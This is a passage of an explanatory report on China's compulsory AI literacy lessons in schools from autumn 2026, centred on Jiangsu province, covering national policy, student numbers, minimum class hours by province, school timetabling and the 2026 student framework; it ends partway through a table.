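# China's new AI lessons in primary and secondary schools, autumn 2026

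## What began in Chinese schools in autumn 2026?

In September 2026, every primary and secondary school in Jiangsu, a coastal province of about 85 million people just north of Shanghai, had to start teaching artificial intelligence (AI). The provincial education department announced the order in English in *Jiangsu brings AI classes to every primary and secondary school* (2026). The order covers all 12 grades, from six-year-olds to students about to sit the university entrance exam.

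The lessons are called *rengong zhineng tongshi ke* in Chinese, or "AI general education course". "General" means that they are for everyone, unlike advanced courses for children who already program and robotics clubs, both of which some schools had plenty of before 2026. The general course aims to teach AI literacy, meaning the knowledge, skills and habits a person needs to understand AI, use it sensibly and judge its output.

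Chinese children spend six years in primary school (grades 1 to 6) and three in junior high (grades 7 to 9), and the law makes those nine years compulsory (*Education at scale*, 2025, from CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel). Senior high (grades 10 to 12) is optional, and some students go to a vocational school instead. The school year starts around 1 September. Curriculum planners measure time in class hours of 40 to 45 minutes, so a rule of "eight class hours a year" means eight lessons, or five to six hours in total.

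Several levels of government make decisions about the course. The Ministry of Education publishes guidelines and sets the national aim, which since a November 2024 notice has been near-universal AI education by 2030. Provinces turn that aim into a requirement with minimum hours and an outline of content. Cities and districts can set more ambitious targets. Gulou, a district of Nanjing, aimed for full coverage in its schools by autumn 2026. Each school then schedules the lessons. One Nanjing primary school planned a lesson every two weeks, and another put its lessons in the first week of each month.

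### The start in Jiangsu

Jiangsu province launched what it called a full-coverage project on 18 August, two weeks before term. At the ceremony in Nanjing, the provincial capital, Fu Zhuyu, a deputy head of the education department, told cities and schools to treat the AI course as a "hard task", official language for a non-negotiable target. The local outlet Ziniu News (紫牛新闻) reported his speech in *自今年秋季学期起，江苏中小学要实现人工智能通识课全覆盖* (2026), including an instruction to use the last days of the holidays to work out detailed plans.

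Too few schools in Jiangsu province were offering the course, and teachers and teaching materials were scarce, according to Cheng and Wang (程 and 王, 2026), in *今秋江苏中小学全面开设人工智能通识课*. Over the summer the education department streamed training for teachers, put free course materials online and prepared online classes for remote schools that could not run the course on their own.

In August, Jiangsu's plan, summed up in a twelve-character Chinese slogan, was for every school to offer the course, every class to get it and every student to learn (Anier 阿妮尔, *江苏：启动全省中小学人工智能通识教育课全覆盖项目*, 2026). On 9 October, Xinhua Daily (新华日报), the newspaper of Jiangsu's Communist Party committee, used the same slogan in a headline that presented the goal as an established fact (*人工智能“校校开课、班班覆盖、人人学习”在江苏成为常态*, 2026). The province certainly ordered the lessons and many schools began them. But some caution seems right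 about the claim that every class in every school was getting them by early October, because it rests on the word of officials and a provincial paper, and its wording dates from before the school term.

Journalists found first lessons in at least five cities. In Nanjing, Tianzheng Primary School expanded from a pilot to lessons for all its pupils. It was one of seven schools whose plans Ziniu News published on the eve of term in *新学期，南京娃的课表上新了！南京AI通识教育“百花齐放”* (2026). New grade 10 students at Suzhou No. 3 High School had the subject on their timetable and began with AI in daily life, such as unlocking a phone with one's face. About a hundred schools in Wuxi gave a first lesson in the opening week, with help from companies and universities. Nantong's schools started the term on 1 September, and *江苏南通：开学第一天，人工智能通识课这样上* (Nantong Net 南通网, 2026) described a move from special projects at some schools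 to lessons for all students. In Yangzhou, a grade 7 teacher discovered that everyone in her class had already used AI. The Suzhou, Wuxi and Yangzhou accounts come from *当AI叩响课堂的门* by Zou and Su (邹 and 苏, 2026), who toured Jiangsu province in October for the national newspaper Guangming Daily.

The lessons also reached smaller places. Xinhua Daily found a grade 10 course at a senior high school in Huai'an, in northern Jiangsu. On 22 September a teacher at a township primary school in Xuyi county gave a lesson that 11 rural schools in ten of Jiangsu's 13 cities joined online. However, reporters tend to visit schools with impressive facilities or lessons. Kelihua Middle School in Nanjing, the first school described in the Xinhua Daily article, has an AI laboratory for 50 students and a library that lends books by face recognition, so it is unlikely to be typical of Jiangsu schools.

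### What was new and what was not

Beijing and Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, had required AI lessons for every student since autumn 2025. CGTN's *From robots to reality* gave the minimum as eight class hours a year in Beijing and ten in Hangzhou, where the requirement covered every grade from primary to senior high.

This casts doubt on a popular claim about Jiangsu, which Xinhua Daily calls the first place in China to cover a whole province with AI lessons. Beijing has the administrative rank of a province, and its schools were under a similar rule a year earlier. The claim holds if it excludes cities with provincial rank, or if it means that schools are actually teaching the lessons and not just required to. Confirming the second would take a count of those schools. Jiangsu is much larger and more varied than Beijing, with many rural schools.

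Individual schools had started earlier. Kelihua Middle School has given every grade 7 student a weekly AI lesson since September 2020, for a total of 32 class hours in the year, and more than 4,000 students have taken the course. Jiangsu's new minimum for junior high is 12 class hours a year, or 36 over three years, so on paper the province now requires every junior high to teach roughly as many hours as Kelihua already did.

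Kelihua is one of the "AI education base schools" that the ministry picked to go first. In remarks published by Huanqiu (环球网), Zhou Dawang, the head of the ministry's science and technology department, said there were 509 of these schools. China has about 196,000 primary and regular secondary schools, so roughly one in 385 was picked.

Some of the content was already on the timetable, too. At a Nanjing primary school attached to Nanjing Normal University, the information technology textbooks for grades 3 to 6 all have a unit on AI, and the school counts those lessons towards the new course. Baochuan Primary School, also in Nanjing, takes the time for its AI lessons from information technology and a subject called integrated practice, and prints both names on the timetable. For children in the middle grades of such schools, some of the material introduced in September was probably familiar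 content under a new name.

From September 2026, Jiangsu province expected every school, including village schools and schools for deaf children, to teach AI lessons in every grade. Until that summer, a child's chance of learning how AI works had depended largely on whether the school had an interested head teacher, a laboratory or a place on a pilot scheme.

Outside Jiangsu, the rollout was less even. Shandong, the next province up the coast, issued teaching guidelines in August 2026, and Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang, had introduced AI literacy classes by July. The lessons began locally, at different times and with different minimum hours, under a national policy with a 2030 deadline, rather than as a nationwide launch. The ministry published its framework of what students should know about AI on 30 November 2026, three months after Jiangsu's schools began teaching the course.

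### How many students the policy concerns

News reports differ on the number of students in China's school system. *China Focus* (2026), a July report by the state news agency Xinhua, gives more than 220 million. *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026), a November Reuters report published in The Business Times, gives almost 200 million. Both figures can be traced to the ministry's statistics, but they cover different groups of students.

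The ministry itself uses the higher number. At a press conference on 4 December 2026 Tian Zuyin, who runs its basic education department, spoke of 430,000 schools, 220 million students and 15.77 million teachers, as Yuan (袁, 2026), in *教育部：我国中小学幼儿园在校生2.2亿人*, reported. His figure covers kindergartens. The breakdown is in the ministry's annual statistical bulletin, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), which leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan:

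| Stage | Grades | Students in 2025 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1 to 6 | 101.8 |
| Junior high | 7 to 9 | 55.1 |
| Regular senior high | 10 to 12 | 30.4 |
| **Primary to regular senior high** | **1 to 12** | **187.3** |
| Secondary vocational | after grade 9 | 11.2 |
| Kindergarten | before grade 1 | 32.3 |

Including kindergartens raises the total from 187.3 million to 219.5 million, which matches Tian's figure of 220 million. Including vocational schools instead gives 198.5 million, which is very likely the source of Reuters' "almost 200 million". The figure of 430,000 schools also includes kindergartens, which make up more than half of it.

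The best figure for lessons that run from grade 1 to grade 12 is about 187 million students, or a little under 200 million if vocational students are included. The ministry hopes to reach that many by 2030. The 187 million, 200 million and 220 million figures don't show how many students had an AI lesson in autumn 2026.

### The words the lessons use

Three technical terms come up again and again in the lessons and in the rules around them.

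Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. It is the kind most students have used, but they also study AI that does not generate content, such as systems that recognise faces at the school gate or sort photographs of fruit by type.

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It predicts a likely next piece of text, adds it, and repeats this until it has an answer. Chatbots such as Doubao, a Chinese app from ByteDance, are based on these models. In the first lesson, one of the Suzhou students exclaimed that AI was basically about predicting the greatest probability, "a mathematical problem", which is a fair first description of language models.

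A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The definition of the model suggests why this happens, since a sentence can be a very likely continuation and still be untrue. Chen Yi, a professor at Nanjing Normal University who trains schoolteachers, repeatedly warns them about hallucination. According to Zou and Su, he says that large models will talk nonsense with a perfectly straight face.

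### Learning about AI and learning with AI

The new lessons are meant to teach students about AI itself, for instance how a program learns from examples or why its answer might be wrong. Much of the coverage of "AI in Chinese schools" is about a different kind of lesson, in which AI software helps students learn a subject such as mathematics or chemistry.

The July report from Xinhua has both within a few paragraphs. At Beijing No. 13 Secondary School an AI program went through weeks of data on each student's classwork, homework and quiz results, and then drew up mathematics questions for students at different levels. That is teaching with AI, and the students could finish the class without learning anything about the program. In the Wenzhou AI literacy classes students used generative AI to make digital characters who introduce the city in its own dialect, and there AI was at least part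 of the subject. Reuters' figure of almost 200 million comes in a sentence about "AI-assisted learning", so it too describes the size of the system in which teaching with AI is spreading. (The school that Reuters visited, a private academy in Beijing that charges US$39,000 a year and wrote its own curriculum, says little about the general course in either sense.)

Xinhua Daily's October article on Jiangsu also mixes the new AI course with the use of AI in other subjects. It begins with the course, then describes a chemistry teacher in Nanjing who used an AI tool to build a detective game about fuels, in which students investigate the smoke and explosions in an old house. This sounds like a good chemistry lesson, but it is an AI lesson only if she also explains how the tool made the game or where it went wrong.

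A lesson that uses AI sometimes becomes a lesson about AI, when the teacher stops to discuss the tool. Xinhua's *China Focus* report of June 2026 describes an English teacher in Shenyang, in the north-east, whose image generator drew a character called Kitty as a cat, though Kitty was a person. She used the mistake to show her class the limits of what a machine understands.

In Jiangsu the distinction also affects which periods count as AI education. Nantong's schools may teach the general course in its own periods, within other subjects, as part of practical projects or in after-school sessions. The Nanjing school with the AI units in its textbooks also includes AI work in science, art and other subjects in its course plan, which describes AI there as a tool that supports each subject. A school could therefore record a science period as AI education even if the class used an AI tool without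 discussing it, and the province could count those students as covered although they hadn't been taught about AI.

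## How did the lessons come to be required?

No national law sets hours for AI lessons in China. The central government's aims, guides and instructions grew firmer between 2024 and 2026, and some local governments acted before the ministry told them to.

### The national documents

The earliest document behind the requirement is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. It was mainly a plan for industry and research, but it also called for AI courses in primary and secondary schools. One early result in Jiangsu concerned industry rather than school timetables. In May 2018 the province's economic and information commission (江苏省经济和信息化委员会, 2018) issued *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见*, an order to carry out the plan by building up the AI industry, and sent it to the economic commissions of Jiangsu's cities.

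Education officials in Shenzhen and Shanghai, two of China's richest cities, took up AI education before the ministry set a national goal for schools. In July 2023 the Shenzhen Municipal Education Bureau issued its *Work Plan for Promoting Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools*, which set 2025 as the target for a local AI curriculum. Shanghai's education commission followed in September 2024 with a three-year plan, *上海市推进实施人工智能赋能基础教育高质量发展的行动方案（2024-2026年）*, and cited the 2017 plan as part of its basis.

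The ministry set its own aim on 18 November 2024, in a notice that its General Office sent to every provincial education department and put online two weeks later. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published a full English translation, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024). The aim is to "basically universalize" AI education in primary and secondary schools by 2030. "Basically" means a province could miss a few schools and still claim success. The aim also concerns what schools teach, not what students learn, so Reuters goes a little too far when it writes that Beijing wants AI literacy to be universal among schoolchildren by 2030.

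A province could probably have obeyed the 2024 notice without giving any child a separate AI lesson. The notice required local governments to spend more on AI education and plan training for teachers, and it required local education departments to assess regularly how schools were doing. But the ministry only encouraged them to put AI into the local curriculum, the part of the timetable that national rules leave to local authorities, and set no class hours. It also let schools spread the subject across information technology, science, integrated practice, labour education and after-school sessions.

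In May 2025 the ministry added two guidelines, one setting goals for general AI education at each stage of schooling and the other covering how students, teachers and administrators may use generative AI. The Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025), a briefing by its staff at the embassy in Beijing, summarises both. The guidelines gave schools a common idea of what to teach, but because they were only guidance, provinces did not have to make time for it.

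The State Council returned to the subject in August 2025 with its "AI Plus" guideline, which covers the use of AI across the economy and public services. According to a summary in *教育改革资讯*, a digest from Shandong's education research institute (山东省教育科学研究院, 2026), the passages on education are largely about using AI to teach, for example through AI study companions. One clause covers AI education at every stage of schooling. The clause is brief, but it came from the cabinet, which outranks both the ministry and the provincial governments, and the ministry could now cite it when instructing provinces.

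The ministry made the lessons a requirement on 2 April 2026 in the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which it issued jointly with the state planning commission, the industry and science ministries and the National Data Administration. Schools are to offer AI courses "fully, in sufficient quantity, and with high quality". AI education is to enter local curricula everywhere, which the 2024 notice had only encouraged. The ministry is also to guide local authorities as they write AI curriculum guidelines. The English translation is slightly unclear about who decides the class hours, but the Chinese text reads most naturally as requiring the local guidelines to set goals, content and class hours for each stage. The five departments also tell local authorities and schools to write implementation plans that suit their own circumstances.

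So the ministry required local documents to specify class hours but left the number to local authorities. This probably reflects how the policy had developed. Guangdong had set minimum hours in April 2025 and Beijing in July 2025, and Zhejiang had published provincial guidance that October. The action plan required the rest of the country to do what some of its richest provinces were already doing. In August 2026, the People's Daily article *人工智能进课堂，如何学得更好* (人民日报, 2026) still described full inclusion in local curricula as the ministry's next step.

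The five-year plan for education outranks the action plan but is much less detailed. The State Council (国务院, 2026) addressed *教育发展“十五五”规划* to all provincial governments and central ministries on 22 June and made it public a week later, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to build strong educational system in 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026). One sentence of the plan covers AI education in schools, in a paragraph that also deals with reading and the national language. Two other passages could matter more in the long run. The State Council wants a coordinated design for the whole 12-year school curriculum and faster work on an education code, a single body of law for the sector. Either could give AI lessons a firmer national basis, though the plan contains no promise of that.

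The most recent document is the 2026 framework, which describes the knowledge, skills, ways of thinking and values that students should acquire at each stage. 中国教育新闻网, an education news site, published the covering notice in *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (2026). The ministry's General Office sent the notice to provincial education departments on 17 November and told them to base courses, teaching, staffing and assessment on the framework. Schools may still develop their own courses. The notice doesn't set class hours either. Provinces that had already written an outline, such as Jiangsu, presumably now have to check it against the framework.

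### From the ministry to a timetable in Jiangsu

Jiangsu already had a provincial action plan on AI in education for 2025 to 2027, which included faster progress on AI general education at all stages. The province also issued a curriculum outline, *中小学人工智能课程指导纲要*. Zou and Su report that it divides the 12 grades into four bands, each with its own emphasis. The outline and the province's minimum hours for primary, junior high and senior high gave Jiangsu the goals, content and hours that the national action plan expects of local authorities.

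On 18 August, Fu Zhuyu of the education department called the course a "hard task" and presented full coverage as Jiangsu's way of carrying out the national action plan and the country's digital education strategy. Xiao Hao, a deputy director of the provincial data centre that hosted the ceremony, told Ziniu News that the project existed to meet a requirement the department had already set. The newspaper gives no title or document number for that requirement. Officials may have put it in writing, but the public record of the order consists largely of a speech, interviews and press reports.

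Cities worked out the details differently. Wuxi made the course a regular part of schooling across the city. Nanjing's educational equipment centre led the drafting of a standard for AI laboratories, published in June 2026. It is a "group standard", which Chinese organisations adopt voluntarily, so schools can measure their equipment against it but are not obliged to buy any.

Schools made the final decisions about content. Under the provincial outline, grades 7 to 9 should concentrate on technology and practice, which leaves teachers much to decide. Wang Yuan, an information technology teacher at Zhongying Middle School in Nanjing, told Xinhua Daily about a plan that starts with software in grade 7, moves on to hardware in grade 8 and returns to ethics in grade 9. At the city's school for the deaf, deputy head Hua Yufeng had to remove everything that depended on sound from the teaching materials.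 He called this translating the ordinary AI course into the language of a deaf school.

National policy also reached school timetables in Guangdong, as it did in Jiangsu. Guangzhou's education bureau (广州市教育局) has its own measures for 2025 to 2027, *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施（2025-2027年）*. They begin by citing a national education plan, the 2024 notice and a provincial plan, then specify class hours for particular grades. The city set its own minimum, whereas reports from Jiangsu describe a single minimum for the whole province.

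### What "binding" means, and how many provinces have a binding plan

A city education bureau has to follow an instruction from the provincial education department, much as an employee has to follow one from a manager. The instruction is not a law, and a parent whose child gets no AI lessons would have a hard time enforcing it. Lower offices comply because higher ones inspect and assess them. In the 2024 notice, the ministry told local education departments to include AI education in their assessments of school quality, so a head teacher who ignores the subject risks a poor assessment.

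An order to carry out a plan demands only as much as the plan itself does. In 2024 Shanghai's education commission told district bureaus to carry out its three-year plan conscientiously, but the plan's general aims include encouraging and helping schools to offer AI teaching. A district could follow the order faithfully while some of its schools did very little. A minimum number of class hours is much harder to evade, because an inspector can compare it with the timetable.

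The best-known figure on binding plans comes from the Reuters investigation of November 2026, which reviewed provincial "AI+ education" blueprints and found that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities had rolled out binding plans. Reuters doesn't give an exact number, list the places or define "binding" where it reports the figure. If the figure covers all 31 provincial-level governments in mainland China, including autonomous regions such as Ningxia, which Reuters uses as an example, "nearly half" would mean 14 or 15.

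The blueprints cover AI in education generally, so they don't show that 14 or 15 provinces require AI lessons. Several of the examples Reuters gives are of other uses of AI: student health monitoring in Beijing, facial recognition in Guizhou's classrooms, and the planned analysis of recorded lessons from 14,000 classrooms in Yunnan. A province could have a binding plan for all of these and still leave decisions about AI lessons to its schools.

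At least five provincial-level governments have set minimum hours for AI teaching: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Shandong and Jiangsu. Others may have done so with less publicity. All five are on or near the east coast, and they include some of the country's wealthiest places. Reuters found that Ningxia and Gansu, two poorer regions in the north-west, plan to include AI literacy in school entrance exams by 2027. That would probably matter more to many families than any minimum number of hours.

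Even a binding plan is little evidence of what schools actually do. Ted Mo Chen, chief of staff at the education technology company ClassIn, told Reuters that implementation was "all over the place" and that few schools he had visited had integrated AI into the curriculum effectively. His company sells to schools and his evidence comes from his own visits, but his account is consistent with a system in which each province, city and school writes its own plan.

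### Why the government wants the lessons

At the start of the 2024 notice, the ministry says it wants to "build a talent reserve" for what it calls new quality productive forces, meaning growth that comes from advanced technology. It also wants to find young people with a gift for AI and train them further. The notice cites Communist Party meetings and a speech by President Xi Jinping as grounds. It is good evidence of the ministry's aims, but it cites no research on whether school lessons produce more or better engineers, so it doesn't show that the lessons will achieve those aims.

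A handful of lessons a year will not train an AI researcher, and if talent were the only aim, it would make more sense to spend the money on clubs and selective programmes. However, Cheng Songquan, a researcher at Zhejiang Normal University, argues that every school needs to take part because a few excellent schools cannot supply the reserve of talent needed for national innovation. The Shandong institute reprinted his argument in its digest. It is plausible, since nobody knows in advance where gifted programmers will come from, but he gives no figures to support it.

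A closely related aim is to strengthen China's technology and economy. When the ministry presented the action plan in April 2026, Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026) linked the plan to China's efforts to develop AI and adapt its economy to it. The five departments wrote that they want China's "smart education" to be among the most influential in the world by 2030. Xi had already given the subject political weight at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, where, according to the Australian briefing, he described AI education at all levels as fundamental to educational reform.

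Protection from misuse became a prominent aim later. In 2024 the ministry included one sentence on teaching students to use AI tools, especially generative ones, appropriately. By November 2026 its priorities looked different. The covering notice to the 2026 framework does not mention a talent reserve. It refers to the literacy students need to live in a society full of AI, and tells local authorities to prevent misuse and abuse of the technology. The ministry's announcement described the framework's core idea as human leadership in work that people and machines do together. The action plan lists more dangers, including AI-assisted fraud, academic cheating and leaks of private data, but it does so in a passage on regulating AI products in education, so the list is only indirect evidence of why the government wants lessons. The Yangzhou class of experienced AI users is a better reason to take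 the protective motive seriously. One class proves little about the country, but children who already use chatbots have an immediate need to know how chatbots go wrong.

Foreign accounts put more stress on rivalry. Reuters writes that China sees AI as central to its economic future and its technological rivalry with the United States, and hopes that early exposure will produce home-grown breakthroughs. It quotes no Chinese official or document to support this, and the education ministry did not respond to its request for comment. Reuters also contrasts China with the United States, where, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, guidance on AI education is decentralised and nonbinding. That is evidence of a difference in how the two countries organise schooling, but it doesn't show that one is teaching its children in order to beat the other.

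The Australian briefing has a milder interpretation, in which the lessons serve innovation, industrial upgrading and the digital economy. It rests mainly on official documents and doesn't mention the United States. (It is not error-free: a footnote says that the ministry never released the full text of the 2024 notice, which had been online since that December.)

Chinese sources do use the language of competition. In April 2025 a commentator in China Education Daily called AI a strategic high ground in the competition between great powers. The commentator then called on universities to create new degree programmes and do more research, but made no comparable demand of primary schools. Neither the 2024 notice nor the action plan names the United States. Rivalry very likely helps to explain why AI ranks so high among the government's priorities. But the documents give much more direct evidence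 of domestic motives for teaching it to every six-year-old: a larger pool of talent, a stronger economy and, increasingly, students who can use AI without relying on it to do their thinking.

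## How much time do the lessons get?

Chinese provinces and cities that have set a minimum for AI lessons usually set it between 6 and 16 class hours a year; there is no national minimum. A Chinese school year has about 35 teaching weeks, so that means one lesson every two to six weeks.

### The required hours

Beijing requires at least eight class hours per academic year, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to introduce AI courses across primary, secondary schools* (2025), on the city's work plan, and Yang's *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (2025), on the curriculum outline that followed. Some reports mistakenly give the figure as eight per term, which is twice as much. For Hangzhou, Sarkar (2025) reports a minimum of ten in *China's Hangzhou makes AI classes compulsory in schools amid nationwide push*.

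Shandong's August 2026 outline sets a lower minimum for the two youngest grades, according to Liu (刘, 2026, *山东规范中小学人工智能通识教育 严禁AI代写作业替代备课授课*). Jiangsu's minimum rises with each stage of schooling, Xinhua Daily reported. Yu (余, 2026, *湖南中小学人工智能教育迎来新政*) reported in October that Hunan has set a minimum of eight from autumn 2026. Hunan is at least the sixth provincial-level government with a minimum, and the first of the six that is well away from the coast.

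Reports on Guangdong differ on how much time junior high students get. *Guangdong launches AI education from early age* (Zheng, 2025) gives ten hours a year, while *Guangdong launches comprehensive plan for AI education in schools* (Shenzhen Daily, 2025) gives one lesson every two weeks, or about 17 a year. The figures for Guangzhou, the provincial capital, come from the city's education bureau, and the others come from press reports on official documents.

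| Place | Minimum class hours per academic year | Total for grades 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 6 in grades 1–2, 8 in grades 3–9 | 68 |
| Beijing | 8 | 72 |
| Hunan | 8 | 72 |
| Guangdong | 6 in grades 1–4, 10 in grades 5–6, 10 or about 17 in grades 7–9, about 17 in grades 10–11 | 74 or about 95 |
| Jiangsu | 8 in primary, 12 in junior high, 16 in senior high | 84 |
| Hangzhou | 10 | 90 |
| Guangzhou | 6 in grades 1–2, about 17 in grades 3–8 | about 115 by the end of grade 8 |
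| Shanghai | 30, according to Reuters | unclear |

Shanghai's figure of 30 hours is an outlier, but it is unclear whether it applies to each grade or to a whole stage of schooling. If it applies to each grade, a child there would have 270 hours of AI lessons by the end of grade 9, four times as many as in Shandong. That is possible, since Shanghai is rich and started early.

The Jiangsu education department's announcement, *Jiangsu brings AI classes to every primary and secondary school*, mentions "nearly 800 hours" of structured courses. Universities and companies supply these materials for schools to choose from. A student who got exactly the Jiangsu minimum for all 12 years would have 132 class hours.

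The rules also treat the exam years differently. Guangzhou's rule of one lesson a fortnight stops after grade 8, just before the year of the senior high entrance exam, and Guangdong's rule for senior high leaves out grade 12. Jiangsu's minimum applies in both exam years, though some grade 12 classes may not spend the full 16 periods on AI in the months before the university entrance exam. Shandong sets no number for senior high, where students can choose a module called "Introduction to AI". Li and Liu (李 and 刘, 2026) reported in *全市中小学开设人工智能通识课* that Yantai, a city in Shandong, is stricter and makes AI a required part of information technology in regular senior high schools.

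### How schools find the periods

Schools in Nanjing and Nantong have very different timetables. The plans in this table come from Ziniu News and Nantong Net. The yearly figures for monthly and fortnightly lessons are estimates.

| School | Plan | Class hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baochuan Primary, Nanjing | Periods taken from information technology and integrated practice | 6 in grades 1–2, 8 in grades 3–6 |
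| Tiebei branch of Nanjing Normal University's primary school | At least 4 a term within information technology, grades 3–6 | 8 |
| Jinling Hexi School, Nanjing | First week of each month, grades 3–6 | about 9, if one lesson each time |
| Zilang No. 1 Primary, Nantong | Dedicated periods | 8 in lower grades, 12 above |
| Experimental school attached to Nantong Middle School | At least 6 a term | 12 |
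| Tianzheng Primary, Nanjing | At least 6 a term in lower grades, 8 a term above | 12 or 16 |
| Youfu Xijie Primary, Nanjing | One a fortnight | about 17 |
| Kelihua Middle School, Nanjing | One a week in grade 7 | 32 |

Baochuan's six hours for grades 1 and 2 are below the provincial minimum of eight. Tianzheng, in the same district of Nanjing, has the same two numbers, six and eight, but per term instead of per year. Tianzheng may have decided to teach twice as much, or someone may have confused terms with years, as some reports on Beijing did.

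The simplest way to fit the hours in is to teach AI as a subject with its own periods. In Yantai, these periods should in principle come from the time that national subjects leave free for local or school-based courses. Even then, a weekly slot may not mean a weekly AI lesson. Grade 2 at Zilang No. 1 Primary has a weekly period labelled "thinking and expression / AI general education", but the period rotates between AI and other courses.

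Many schools teach AI in information technology lessons instead. Shandong's outline makes information technology the main subject for the AI course, with contributions from mathematics, the sciences and other subjects. This works best in grades 3 to 8, where the national curriculum has information technology as a separate subject. Younger children need another arrangement, and the Tiebei school uses science lessons in grades 1 and 2. Several primary schools in Suzhou also combine the AI course with science, according to Xinhua Daily. Beijing lets schools teach AI as a separate course or within other subjects, but instructs them in its outline to coordinate the teaching so that students don't get the same material twice.

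Project work is harder to count. The Tiebei school plans at least four class hours of projects a term in every grade, in which students consult the school's AI assistant or use AI to make pictures and videos. Counting those hours as AI education would double the school's total for grades 3 to 6, from 8 a year to 16. *Beijing makes AI education compulsory in public schools* (Zou Shuo, 2025) describes a Beijing school where grade 7 students take a one-term information technology course on how AI works, and students in grades 8 and 9 do AI activities within other subjects, such as designing an AI study companion. The school also takes students to universities and technology companies.

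After-school time is the easiest to find for AI lessons. Shandong requires every primary and junior high school to offer at least one after-school activity with AI content. Guangzhou encourages schools to run an after-school AI course or activity each term if they have the means, which its education bureau describes as a supplement to the general course. Nantong's schools may teach the general course itself in after-school sessions. If attendance is voluntary, a school could offer all the required hours without every student getting them.

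Schools in Shandong may also spread the hours out or bunch them together. Either eight lessons in one "AI week" or one lesson a month would meet the minimum.

### What share of school time this is

Shandong requires at least 68 class hours over the nine compulsory years, with six a year for two years and eight a year for the other seven. A class hour lasts 40 to 45 minutes, so the total is 45 to 51 hours.

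The total to compare it with comes from the Ministry of Education's 2022 curriculum plan for compulsory education. The plan sets 26 class hours a week in grades 1 and 2, 30 in grades 3 to 6, and 34 in grades 7 to 9. There are 35 weeks of new teaching a year, except in grade 9, which has 33. So the total is:

2 × 26 × 35 + 4 × 30 × 35 + 2 × 34 × 35 + 34 × 33 = 9,522 class hours

Dividing 68 by 9,522 gives about 0.7 percent. The same sum gives about 0.9 percent for Jiangsu and about 1.2 percent for Guangzhou.

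The added time is probably smaller still. The 2022 plan allots information technology 1 to 3 percent of total class hours, or roughly 95 to 286 hours. Of Shandong's 68 hours, 48 fall in grades 3 to 8. A school that took all 48 from information technology would give AI between about a sixth and a half of that subject's time, without adding any class time overall.

### Is it enough?

Lessons that take up 0.7 percent of school time may be too little to teach anything that lasts. At eight lessons a year, four or five weeks pass between one lesson and the next, and children forget a lot in a month. A teacher who first reviews the last lesson has little time left for the new one. Huang and Li (黄 and 李, 2025) reported in *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* that each of Beijing's first 160 ready-made lessons includes a video of about 15 minutes. That leaves students in a full-sized class 25 to 30 minutes to try something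 themselves.

People who run the courses treat time as a constraint. Bao Guixia, a deputy head of Kelihua Middle School, told Xinhua Daily that a course for everyone has to work in ordinary large classes and within the limits on hours, staff and class size. Her school's timetable is well above the minimum. In *实施人工智能通识课，教师需过“三道关”*, an article in China Education Daily, Zeng, Huang and Yuan (曾, 黄 and 袁, 2026) suggest that teachers in training should work on how to look after every child when class hours are limited. They also warn that if teachers don't believe in the course, it will become something schools do for show. None of them says that the minimum is too low, but the article's examples include Longhua, a district of Shenzhen that has developed 96 class hours of AI course material, more than the compulsory-years minimum in most of the places listed above.

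Chinese officials have a strong reason to keep AI lesson time short, because students already have too much to do. Since 2021 national policy has been to cut homework and private tutoring. In November 2026 a Shandong education official, Yuan Guangquan, presented the AI course as part of a wider reform of the school week. *每天一节体育课+AI通识课！* (Sun [孙], 2026) describes this reform in terms of addition and subtraction. The province is adding AI lessons for everyone, but it also wants to trim class hours in the compulsory grades and give students more time to study on their own. The same reform includes a daily physical education lesson, so a Shandong child would have more physical education in two weeks than AI in a year.

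However, concern about workload is only a reason not to add lessons to the week. A province could double the AI hours without lengthening the week by taking more time from other subjects. The main disagreement is over which lessons AI should replace. The current minimums mostly avoid this disagreement because the hours come from information technology, integrated practice and local courses, which matter much less for entrance exams than Chinese or mathematics.

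Another reply is that students learn much outside timetabled lessons. Mu, Xie and Hu (穆, 谢 and 胡, 2026), in *中小学如何开好人工智能课程*, recommend two tracks, AI courses and everyday learning, so that students use in daily life what they learn in class. Youfu Xijie Primary plans something similar, with short AI items on the school's screens and loudspeakers, an AI corner in each classroom and a class meeting on AI every term. This takes almost no lesson time. But posters and broadcasts are a weak substitute for a teacher who can answer questions, and the idea works much better in a school that already has a lesson every fortnight than as a replacement for missing lessons.

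Eight hours are too few to teach programming, but they are probably enough for a child to see a program learn from examples, catch a chatbot in a mistake, and return to both ideas at a harder level each year. This assumes the lessons take place. Yantai says its schools have had a minimum of six or eight hours since autumn 2025, but in October 2026 the city again told every school to offer the course and forbade using the hours for anything else.

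## What should students know at each age?

By the end of senior high, a Chinese student should be able to explain roughly how AI works, use it on a real problem, find faults in its output and take responsibility for the result. This summarizes the Ministry of Education's 2026 framework, which lists 12 things students should acquire, called indicators, in four areas: values, knowledge, skills and thinking. The ministry describes each indicator separately for primary school, junior high and senior high.

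### The 12 indicators

Tang and Liu (唐 and 刘, 2026) listed all 12 in their Guangming Daily article, *如何培养学生做AI的主人*. The explanations in this table follow that article and the ministry's answers to questions in *教育部基础教育司负责人就《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》答记者问* (Jiao [焦], 2026). The ministry explains the four kinds of thinking together, so those rows partly rely on the usual meaning of the terms.

| Area | Indicator | What it covers |
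|---|---|---|
| Values | Putting people first | People stay in charge of AI and answer for what they do with it |
| Values | Sustainable development | Effects of AI on fairness, the environment and later generations |
| Knowledge | Basic principles of AI | Main concepts, how the technology works, what it can't do |
| Knowledge | AI and society | Opportunities and problems for individuals and for society |
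| Skills | Defining and breaking down problems | Setting a goal and splitting it into tasks that AI can help with |
| Skills | Interacting with and guiding AI | Making clear requests and improving the results |
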